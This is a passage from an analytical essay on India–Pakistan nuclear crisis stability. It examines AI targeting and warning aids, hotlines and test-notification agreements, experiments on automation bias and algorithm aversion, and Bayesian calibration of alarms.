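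On 28 November 2008, before the Mumbai attack had fully ended, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, took a call from a man who claimed to be India's foreign minister and threatened imminent war. The caller was an Al Qaeda operative in a Pakistani jail. Zardari believed him, and the armed forces took extra measures to meet an Indian attack. It took hours, and the help of the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, to establish that the call was a hoax. Pakistan's leaders did not strike first even though they believed the warning, but a threatening call leaves more time for checking than a radar track does.

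This record should be treated with caution. As a former national security adviser, Yusuf has an interest in presenting Pakistan as a responsible nuclear power. Nuclear preparations are also secret, so a lack of public evidence does not rule them out. Yusuf and Zeb mention reports of unusual movement around Pakistani nuclear sites in May 2002. Their five cases also leave out the 1999 Kargil war. According to Bruce Riedel, then an adviser to President Clinton, American intelligence saw Pakistan preparing its arsenal for possible deployment during that war.

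Other observers broadly agree about 2025. *Stability under Pressure* (Akhtar, 2026), another Pakistani account, says that Pakistan did not convene its National Command Authority and calls this deliberate restraint. This is compatible with Yusuf and Zeb's statement that the prime minister called a meeting and then cancelled it. India's army chief also reported no Pakistani nuclear threat. SIPRI, quoted in The Tribune's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems* (2026), says that both sides took "deliberate steps to keep the conflict at the conventional level", but that the risk of rapid, unexpected escalation remains serious.

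Indian and Pakistani leaders draw opposite lessons from the same restraint. Two days after the ceasefire, Narendra Modi said that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and would answer terrorist attacks on its own terms. Akhtar reads this as an attempt to make punitive strikes normal while leaving Pakistan to worry about escalation. India has struck harder in each crisis since 2016, and Pakistan's restraint at one level of violence is only modest evidence of how it would behave at a higher level. None of these crises showed what leaders would do if they believed a nuclear missile was in the air.

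### How a targeting aid could shorten the time

Recessed deterrence makes waiting safe only while each government expects enough of its weapons to survive, and a targeting aid could weaken that expectation.

ECAS, the Indian Army's system, estimates the positions of missile units from their emissions and past movements. It outputs a location and perhaps a type of equipment. A launcher for a dual-capable missile looks and transmits much the same whether it is meant to carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. An officer who approves a strike on a "missile unit" may therefore be attacking part of Pakistan's nuclear force without intending to.

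Pakistan's planners cannot inspect the aid. They know an Indian general has claimed it is 94% accurate, but not which missile units he meant. A cautious planner will assume he included nuclear units.

A state whose nuclear forces can be found has an obvious reason to move them. Akhtar expects India's counterforce options and missile defences to put pressure on Pakistan to disperse and conceal its forces and to strengthen its command arrangements. Moving launchers out of their garrisons is fairly harmless, but a dispersed launcher is useless while its warhead is still in a store that the enemy may hit first, so dispersal creates pressure to send out the warheads too. Central storage protects a country from acting on its own false alarms, but it also gives an attacker fewer targets to hit, all in fixed locations.

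Indian intelligence might then detect launchers leaving their bases and have to decide what the movement means. Shivshankar Menon, India's national security adviser from 2011 to 2014, wrote in his book *Choices* (2016) of a "potential gray area" in which India might find it useful to strike first if it were certain that a nuclear launch was imminent. A task force of retired Indian officials had gone further in 2012, proposing that nuclear use should count as having begun once an enemy assembled its weapons and deployed warheads with the intent of using them. An AI decision aid cannot observe intent, so under that definition, steps Pakistan took to protect its arsenal could look like the start of an attack.

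By this point armed launchers would be in the field, making launch on warning physically possible. Missile flight time, which hardly mattered before, would then limit how long leaders could think.

No public evidence shows that events followed this course in 2025. In January 2026, SIPRI still counted every Pakistani warhead as stored. This offers limited reassurance about the next crisis, because the Indian Army described ECAS publicly only in October 2025. The next crisis will be the first in which Pakistan's planners know from the start what India claims ECAS can do.

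### The difficulty of finding every launcher

To disarm Pakistan, India would have to find and destroy almost all of its nuclear weapons and intercept the few it missed. Clary and Narang (2019) concluded that India had greatly expanded the precise weapons, sensors and missile defences it would need, but was "far from achieving" this ability. But they thought that just pursuing it would feed an arms race and create incentives to strike first in a crisis.

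Their reading of India's aims is disputed. According to War on the Rocks, critics of Narang's earlier version of the argument questioned whether Indian policy was shifting at all, whether India had the means, and whether a shift would be destabilising. In The Diplomat, the Indian analyst Manpreet Sethi argued that the basic philosophy of India's deterrence had not changed. But India's aims may matter less to a Pakistani planner than its abilities, since aims can change faster.

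India's satellite imaging has improved. In 2003 its best imaging satellites had a resolution of about six metres, which is nearly useless for finding vehicles. By 2018 it had at least six with a resolution of a metre or better, enough to tell one type of missile from another. Ordinary cameras still cannot take images through cloud or in the dark, and each satellite passes over a given place only at intervals.

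Crews of mobile launchers can use those intervals to move. Suppose a launcher drives away at 40 kilometres an hour just after a satellite has photographed it. If analysts take three hours to find it in the image, it could by then be anywhere within 120 kilometres, an area of about 45,000 square kilometres. If an AI aid finds it in fifteen minutes, the area is about 314 square kilometres. Roads and mountains limit where a heavy vehicle can go, so both areas would be smaller in practice. Fast analysis is probably AI's most important contribution to the hunt for launchers, but it helps only if a drone, another satellite or a missile is available to follow up.

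Finding all of the launchers is also much harder than finding most of them. If there were 50 launchers and an aid had a 94% chance of finding each one (the Indian Army's figure, used here only for illustration), it would miss three on average. If its errors were independent, the chance of finding all 50 would be 0.94⁵⁰, or less than 5%. If each launcher it found then had a 90% chance of being destroyed, about eight of the 50 would survive on average.

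The aid's errors would probably not be independent. Crews with the same training hide in similar places, so an aid that has learned their habits might find nearly all of them, but might miss many at once if those habits changed. An attacker could not know beforehand which would happen.

An Indian leader would therefore be taking an enormous risk with a disarming strike, since a handful of surviving missiles could destroy several cities. But even a Pakistani planner who expects such a strike to fail can worry that someone in Delhi might think it would succeed, so the poor odds reassure outside analysts more than they reassure Pakistani planners.

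SIPRI estimated in 2026, with "considerable uncertainty", that India may occasionally put about 12 warheads on one of its submarines. India's World (2026) notes that this was the first SIPRI yearbook to count any Indian warhead as deployed, and that India's defence ministry has not confirmed any of this assessment. Akram treats the deployment as established, suggests that it may involve all three of India's nuclear-armed submarines, and calls it a dangerous escalation.

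Warheads at sea are more ready for use than warheads in storage, but they are much harder to destroy, which gives India less reason to fire early. Akram worries that a secure force at sea might make India bolder about attacking Pakistan's weapons on land. Both effects are plausible. The first depends on how well India's submarines stay hidden, and the second on whether India believes it can find Pakistan's hidden weapons.

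### Doing without early warning

Mian and colleagues proposed that both states forgo early warning because such a short warning could only trigger a plan made in advance. Even a plan to launch interceptors worried them, since the other side's warning system might mistake the interceptors for an attack.

Even advanced early-warning systems leave little time to decide when the two states are close neighbours. China is building an early-warning system with infrared satellites and large radars. SIPRI cites an American assessment that the satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. By then, a missile on the flattest path from Pakistan to Delhi would have a minute or two left in flight. China's system makes more sense against the United States, whose land-based missiles take about half an hour to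 arrive.

Two decades later, the proposal has become hard to adopt as written. The radars that would warn of a nuclear missile also guide defences against conventional missiles, which the two countries fired at each other in 2025. Neither government will give up that protection, and neither could easily check that the other had done so.

In a more limited version of this idea, each state could keep its radars and the AI aids that interpret them for air defence, but ensure that no nuclear plan depends on their output. This would need no treaty, and a state that expects to survive a first strike would lose almost nothing by it. Because the rival could not verify the arrangement, it would do little to reduce the rival's fears, but it would still protect each country from its own false alarms.

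### Agreements and the gap for cruise missiles

India and Pakistan have several agreements that bear on the problem. South Asian Voices summarises their terms.

| Agreement | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1988, nuclear installations | No attacks on them, and a yearly exchange of lists | Installations that neither side lists |
| 1991, military exercises | Notice of major exercises, and limits on where they take place | Missile launches |
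| 2005, ballistic missile tests | Three days' notice of a five-day test window, with the affected air and sea areas | Cruise missiles |
| 2007, nuclear accidents | Immediate notice of an accident | Accidents with conventional missiles |

The 1988 agreement has lasted well. The two governments exchanged their lists of nuclear installations even on 1 January 2002, less than three weeks after the attack on India's parliament, while both armies were mobilising. A targeting aid could also use the lists to exclude any target near a listed site.

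The 2005 agreement is the most useful to a radar crew. It requires each country to keep test missiles at least 40 kilometres from the border in flight and to land them at least 75 kilometres from it. Any ballistic missile inside the 40-kilometre strip is therefore either an attack or a serious error, and any launch outside a notified window is more suspicious than one inside it. A simple program can apply both rules without machine learning. However, the agreement allows several launches in one window, so a real salvo could at first be mistaken for a test.

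The agreement between India and Pakistan to notify each other of missile tests omits cruise missiles, partly because, according to the Stimson Center, both governments saw ballistic missiles mainly as carriers of nuclear warheads. India still presents its cruise missiles as conventional and fears that notifying Pakistan of their tests would place them in the same category as nuclear ones. The stray missile of 2022 did not change this, because it never became a crisis, India dealt with it by dismissing officers and reviewing procedures, and a new agreement would have looked like a concession to Pakistani criticism.

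India's objection deserves some sympathy, because a firm belief that the BrahMos is conventional would make it less dangerous. One solution would be to model notice of tests on the 1991 agreement, which covers conventional exercises and implies nothing about nuclear weapons. But such notice would not have helped in 2022, because nobody had planned the launch. The missing safeguard was a duty to report any accidental missile launch at once, whatever its warhead.

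South Asian Voices proposed in 2017 that India, Pakistan, China, Russia and the United States join a single system that would cover cruise missiles, allow one launch per window and keep tests 100 kilometres from borders. China was the main obstacle, because it did not accept India as a nuclear equal and regarded secrecy as part of its deterrent. An agreement between India and Pakistan alone would do less to ease India's fear of China, but it would not need China's consent.

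### Hotlines that nobody answers

Akram writes that the hotline between the two countries' directors-general of military operations is their only means of managing a crisis. The Stimson Center counts several hotlines, between military, political and civil-service offices. Akram's description may be closer to how the hotlines work in practice.

| Crisis | Direct contact | What carried the messages |
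|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | The military operations hotline stayed out of use | Public statements and American officials |
| 2008 | A hoax call; the two operations chiefs spoke a month later | Mostly American officials |
| 2019 | India declined a call from Pakistan's prime minister | American officials |
| 2022 | India did not use a hotline to report the stray missile | A public statement two days later |
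| 2025 | India's operations chief missed the first call, then agreed a ceasefire that afternoon | American officials and the hotline |

In February 2021 the two operations chiefs promised to use their hotline to resolve "any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding". The stray missile thirteen months later was a clear example of one. Yusuf and Zeb conclude that, besides a channel, the two governments need fixed procedures that they actually follow during crises. Because of the 2008 hoax, those procedures should include a way to verify who is calling, especially now that software can imitate a voice.

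A hotline is of little use during a supersonic missile's flight, but it is useful in the hours afterwards, when leaders who have waited need to find out what happened. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* warns that in wartime an enemy may jam the line or lie on it, and recommends several independent channels. It also suggests pre-approved messages that would automatically tell the other side that a missile is conventional. The other side would have little reason to trust such a message during a war, because a country launching a nuclear attack could send it too. It would be more believable after an accident. India could have sent one within minutes of its accidental launch in 2022, and Pakistan would have had good reason to accept it, because no second missile followed.

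## Whether people trust machine advice too much or too little

An AI aid's output, like an automatic message reporting an accidental launch, is useful only if the officers who receive it believe it. A crew that fires at an airliner because an aid has labelled it a missile makes what psychologists call an error of commission. Overlooking a real missile that the aid did not flag is an error of omission. Both are forms of automation bias. The opposite mistake, rejecting an aid's correct advice, is called algorithm aversion.

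Experiments have produced all three errors. Which one dominates seems to depend on what people are doing when the advice arrives.

### Errors in simulated cockpits

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving circle centred on a symbol with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed marked points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

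The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the results as percentages. Students missed 41% of the unannounced events with the aid and 3% without it, and they followed 65% of the wrong instructions.

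The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for students without it. But a student who obeyed the aid every time would have scored 88, so human supervision added almost nothing to the machine's performance.

The students underestimated the aid. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, but it was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in giving instructions. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors. People can evidently rely too much on a machine that they underrate, so asking operators whether they trust an aid is a poor way to predict how they will use it.

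Professional pilots did not do much better. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. The pilots later wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone would not justify a shutdown. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to "remember" seeing confirming signs that had not been there. An officer who sincerely tells an inquiry that he checked a target may therefore be mistaken, and a log of what was on his screen would be better evidence.

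Alberdi (2009) argues that omission errors may often come from reasoning under uncertainty rather than laziness. An aid's silence is evidence that there is no threat. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a faint blip is hostile, and the aid flags 94% of hostile aircraft and no friendly ones. If the aid stays silent, the chance falls below 1%, and it makes sense for a busy operator to look elsewhere. The reasoning fails when the 94% is an average and the aid detects some threats poorly, such as missiles that fly very low.

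### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment with future army officers, 236 of the 529 cadets on a compulsory course at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from a 2022 survey of nine countries.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. In most rounds, after answering, they were offered advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The adviser's description mentioned either "extensive testing and training" or testing that was still under way. Participants could then change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether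 the advice was right.

The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice by eye.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted for age, sex and other differences) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
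| Kept their answer after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Agreement minus disagreement that AI is more accurate than humans (percentage points) | −6.9 | +26.6 |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice, and this difference is statistically solid. The figure of about 45% for algorithm aversion is much less solid. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about half of them. Yet Kahn and colleagues count 229 rounds in which cadets rejected correct advice, which would be nearly nine in ten of the rounds where it was correct. Since the cadets were usually right in practice, many had probably already given the correct answer and had nothing to change.

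Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. That conclusion does not follow if their count includes people who agreed with the aid from the start. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer.

The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the description was favourable and 4.6% when it was not, whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good judgement. In real life it probably would be, but in the experiment well-tested advisers were wrong as often as poorly tested ones. A label helps only if the tests behind it were honest and relevant, and an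 Indian gunner who hears that the army's targeting system is 94% accurate cannot tell whether they were.

It is unclear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches all its students about working with AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this may have helped. But neither knowledge of AI, trust in it nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for whether someone was a cadet. The difference could also reflect nationality, since the cadets were American and the public came from nine countries, or timing, since chatbots became widely familiar in the three years between the surveys.

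The cadets earned a small course credit for finishing, regardless of their answers, so they had nothing at stake. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment did not measure omission errors, such as failing to notice a missile that an aid had missed.

### Officers' opinions and soldiers' behaviour

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the full survey from which the public sample came, covering 9,000 adults in Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with moderate experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

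A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. The 16% could reflect good judgement or stubbornness. Among people who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI were better at deciding when to switch, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Serving officers say they are cautious about AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. Each read several scenarios about a large war in which the army used a new AI technology, and details such as its precision and purpose varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for moderately precise AI and 0.70 for the most precise. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when humans kept some control. Lushenko's earlier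 summary, *Trust but verify* (2024), reported that service members question the merits of teaming with machines at all.

These are opinions about imaginary systems, and the airline pilots show that opinions can differ greatly from behaviour. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, comes closer to real use. It describes two experiments with a close replica of an aid used in military targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

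The Israeli personnel knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful. The finding may still be consistent with the cockpit experiments, because the tasks differed. The students and pilots were monitoring several things at once and used the aid to direct their attention, whereas the Israeli personnel were judging strikes that might kill civilians. A radar crew on a busy night works more like the pilots did, and an officer reviewing a list of targets works more like the Israeli personnel did. If the difference in tasks explains the results, radar crews could trust machine advice too much while targeting officers in the same air force trust it too little.

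### Whether time pressure raises reliance

A person with little time might be expected to lean harder on a machine. In the clearest recent test with experts, this was true. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The specialists worked alone at first and, two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. They had a time limit for half of the images on each occasion. The measure of reliance was

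R = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

where I is the specialist's first estimate, A the AI's and F the final one. A specialist who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 60% and settled on 40% would have a reliance of 0.5. Reliance was higher with a time limit than without one, and the difference was statistically significant.

The aid improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of aided estimates, specialists who had been right on their own went wrong after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. Some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, since nobody repeated the task without the aid to show how much estimates change in two weeks. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less.

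Other results are mixed. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which participants with more time were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. Those with more at stake accepted more wrong advice, though this was only a trend. Participants chose how long to think, so they may simply have taken longer on the cases they found hard. Rosbach and colleagues also cite two older studies, one in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and one in which it reduced it.

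In the nine-country survey, harder rounds raised the rate at which people switched their answers after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points. These rounds had both a shorter time limit and a more obscured picture, so the increase cannot be attributed to time alone.

Rushed people may skip whatever takes effort, which would reconcile these findings. People who have already made up their minds may stick with their first answer because evaluating new advice takes effort, while those who see the advice first may accept it because disagreeing takes effort. On a modern air-defence screen, the aid's label may appear together with the track, so the first answer operators have would be the aid's. Time pressure would then tend to increase reliance on the aid, although the experiments do not test this directly.

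Workload matters too, and an aid does not necessarily reduce it. The students in Skitka's study found the task just as difficult with the aid as without it, and did no better at the joystick task with it. Researchers have mostly associated automation bias with doing several tasks at once, but Rosbach and colleagues note that it also occurs in people doing only one. The difficulty of checking the machine's output may itself cause automation bias.

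### Why rare errors are harder to catch

More accurate aids can make people worse at catching the remaining errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking takes effort, and people who check hundreds of times without finding anything tend to stop. If an aid mislabels one track in 1,000 and an operator handles 20 tracks a shift, the operator will encounter an error about once every 50 shifts.

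A more accurate aid can be safer even if the crew catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one aid mislabels 60 of 1,000 tracks and the crew catches half of the errors, so 30 get through. A better aid mislabels only ten, but the crew is used to it being right and catches just one, so nine get through. The crew now acts on 90% of the aid's errors instead of 50%, so a commander who buys the better aid should not count on the crew as a strong second safeguard. The remaining errors may also be concentrated in unfamiliar conditions, such as the first night of a war.

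Lushenko found that officers put the most trust in the most precise systems, which is awkward because they would have the least practice in spotting those systems' mistakes.

With alarms of nuclear attack, the problem is too little trust. An operator who watches for such an attack will have seen only false alarms, however good the equipment. Horowitz and Kahn note that people trust AI less after seeing it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. An experienced crew might therefore believe an aid too readily when it labels an aircraft and too little when it reports a nuclear missile. Their disbelief would nearly always be right, because real attacks are so rare.

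### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Too much trust in automation contributed to two fatal accidents during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft, one of them a British Tornado, and killed three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for recognising friendly aircraft. An error in the automated aid set off a series of human and machine failures, and the army's practice of defaulting to automated settings made them worse.

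In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgement.

An order to trust the machine might have saved the airliner but not the Tornado. Neither accident is a pure example of psychological bias, though. The Patriot crews worked in an organisation that had already decided to rely on automation. As Kahn and colleagues point out, when soldiers follow official procedures that place too much trust in an aid, the fault lies with senior officers, not with the soldiers' psychology. On the *Vincennes*, the recorded data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. They may have misread the system or seen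 what they expected to see, and neither is the same as distrusting a machine.

A more accurate decision aid does not help users who have already decided what they are looking at. The crew of the *Vincennes* had correct information but expected an attack, which makes the case a useful warning for India and Pakistan. The crew at Srinagar in 2019 also expected an attack, and shot down a friendly helicopter that the base's own controllers could have identified.

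### What reduces the errors

Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. Some received ordinary instructions, some were told they had to verify every instruction from the aid, and some were also told about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with each of the aid's instructions.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
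|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.84 |
| Told they must verify | 3.31 |
| Told about automation bias and how to avoid it | 2.59 |

Explaining the bias reduced commission errors by about a third, but even the best-trained group followed more than two in five wrong instructions. No remedy reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The order to verify, the on-screen prompt and the second crew member did not reliably reduce either kind of error. This is the most discouraging result for air defence, where a second operator and an order to check are standard precautions. However, the students had only a few minutes of practice, and the second person was also doing multiplication problems.

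Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. But performance did not significantly change when the experimenters imposed accountability. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable, in which case threatening a crew with punishment would achieve little.

Another idea is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's, so that they have something to compare the advice with. The pathologists did this, and gave their own first estimate slightly more weight than the AI's. The benefit is doubtful under time pressure, though. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites an experiment in which rushed participants who saw the advice first answered faster than those who had to decide before seeing it, and about as accurately.

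A radar crew with four minutes can spare ten seconds to make a judgement before seeing the aid's advice, but that judgement will be independent only if the crew knows something the aid does not. At Srinagar, the crew mistook a helicopter for a drone, and an aid might well have made the same mistake. Asking an officer first could then have produced two matching answers from the same radar track, and perhaps more confidence in the mistake.

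Explanations have a mixed record. *Black Box Warfare* reports that they reduced aversion among the Israeli personnel and led them to evaluate the aid's recommendations more thoughtfully. This helps a targeting officer who rejects good advice, but being more willing to accept advice is useful only if people can still recognise bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best encouraged users to verify the output independently. For an air-defence crew, a short reason that points to a possible check would probably be more useful than an account of how the model weighed the radar echo.

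### Indian and Pakistani crews

No public experiment appears to have tested how Indian or Pakistani military personnel use machine advice, and the nine-country survey included neither country. Students, airline pilots and doctors have all shown automation bias, so radar operators in Punjab are probably susceptible too. The size of the effect is harder to predict, since the West Point results show that it can differ by half between groups of similar age and education.

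Wood and colleagues warn against carrying criticisms from one military AI system to another, and their warning applies to these experiments too. The cadets could check a wing shape by eye, but a crew looking at a distant blip may have only another organisation's information to check it against. The advice given to the cadets was also wrong about half the time, far more often than a military would accept from any aid, so they had more reason to stay alert.

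Rank could also change the results. The cadets decided alone, but at Srinagar one officer assigned the target and a missile unit fired at it. A junior operator who doubts an aid may have to contradict a senior officer who has already accepted its label. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams, and with older officers and non-commissioned ranks. Hierarchy might increase automation bias, or it might prevent a junior operator from acting alone on a false alarm.

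Even less is known about political leaders. The officers in Lushenko's study are the most senior people in any of these studies, and they only rated their trust in hypothetical systems. None of the experiments tested how a minister uses a recommendation aid, or how a crew responds to a warning that their own capital is about to be hit.

Either air force could fill part of this gap on its own. In simulator exercises, instructors could plant a few false hostile labels and leave a few real threats unflagged, then record what each crew did and how long it took. The unflagged threats would be especially informative, because the West Point experiment could not measure whether people miss what a machine fails to flag, and none of Skitka's remedies reduced that error.

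## Whether an aid can give honest probabilities for an attack it has never seen

In a simulator, instructors know which tracks are hostile, so they can compare an aid's probabilities with the truth. Nobody can do this for a real nuclear attack between India and Pakistan, because there has never been one. An aid can still output "70%" for such an attack, and the number will look the same on the screen as a 70% for a drone, even though developers may have checked the drone probabilities against thousands of flights.

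### How testers measure calibration

To check an aid's calibration, testers group its past predictions by stated probability and count how often the event occurred in each group. A reliability diagram plots stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the aid is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If it overstates the danger, they fall below it.

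Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |f_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, N the total number, p_b the group's average stated probability and f_b its observed frequency. The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

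Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A perfect score is zero on both the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE). As ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ConfidenceBench*, a forecaster gets its best expected Brier score only by reporting its true belief, whereas ECE changes with the number of groups the tester sorts answers into. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model also gets a perfect ECE if it gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, even though that confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

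### What one alarm means

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 unexplained tracks is an attack, and that an aid flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless tracks. Among 100,000 tracks, it flags 99 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless tracks. Of its 1,098 alarms, 99 are real, so the chance that any given alarm is an attack is about 9%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to extend:

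odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the alarm when there is an attack divided by its probability when there is none, in this case 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. Multiplying the starting odds of an attack, 1 to 999, by this ratio gives 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few attacks. If the aid wrongly flagged only one harmless track in 1,000, an alarm would mean a 50% chance of attack. That standard is hard to meet. Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that detectors in computer security need very low false-alarm rates, but *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most machine-learning detectors in that field still wrongly flag about one harmless event in 100.

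The rarity of attacks also distorts the measures of calibration. The table applies these measures to four hypothetical aids, again with one attack per 1,000 tracks. The last two aids flag the same tracks and have the error rates given above.

| Probability of attack that the aid reports | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for every track | 0.1% | 0.0010 |
| 0.1% for every track | 0% | 0.0010 |
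| 9% for flagged tracks, almost 0% for the rest | about 0% | 0.0009 |
| 99% for flagged tracks, almost 0% for the rest | 1% | 0.0098 |

The last aid is dangerous because it reports 99% when the true chance is 9%. Yet its ECE is only 1%, because quiet tracks vastly outnumber alarms. The Brier score shows that this aid is poor, but hardly distinguishes the useful one from an aid that always reports 0%. A military buying such software should therefore ask how well calibrated it is among its alarms alone.

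### When a second sensor agrees

If a second sensor of the same quality also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the odds rise by another factor of 99 and the chance of attack reaches about 91%. American missile warning relies on this effect. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators who investigated false alarms, describes how satellites look for the heat of a rocket motor and radars then look for the missile itself. Sunlight on clouds may trigger a false alarm from an infrared telescope, but it does not produce a radar echo.

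Now suppose the crew sees the same two alarms, but whatever causes a false alarm in the first sensor also fools the second two times in three. The second alarm then follows 99% of attacks and 66% of the first sensor's false alarms, so its likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and it raises the chance of attack from 9% to about 13%.

A single faulty chip caused the false alarm of June 1980. The chip, in communications equipment at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, put the number 2 where zeros belonged in messages to other command posts, and displays at two of them showed incoming missiles. Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Software that merged the displays into a single picture could have hidden that disagreement.

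India and Pakistan would find it harder to get independent checks on a warning. Without warning satellites, each would mostly be comparing one radar with another, and the same jamming or flock of birds could affect both radars. Two aids trained on the same library of enemy signals would also share the library's mistakes.

Buying software from several companies may not help much either, since tests of language models show that their errors overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*,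 Sánchez (2026) tested how well models from six laboratories found facts in financial documents. The correlation between models' results was 0.43 under the original marking and 0.21 under a provisional revision, so the size of the overlap is uncertain. None of these tests involved radar, where errors may overlap more or less.

### The same arithmetic for targets

The Indian Army gives a figure of 94% for the accuracy of its own system. Suppose a targeting aid is that accurate both for sites that hold a missile launcher and for sites that do not. Analysts give it 1,000 candidate sites, of which 20 hold launchers. It flags about 19 of the 20, along with about 59 of the 980 empty sites. Only about one in four of the 78 flagged sites holds a launcher.

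If the analysts narrow the list to 100 sites that still include all 20 launchers, the same aid flags about 24 sites, and four in five of those contain launchers. The probability shown beside each target therefore depends as much on how the analysts drew up the list as on the software.

The probability of a nuclear attack cannot be estimated or checked with the methods a targeting staff can use when looking for launchers. That staff can estimate the base rate by comparing the number of launchers the enemy is thought to own with the number of candidate sites, and it can send a drone to check some of the results.

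### No attacks to learn from

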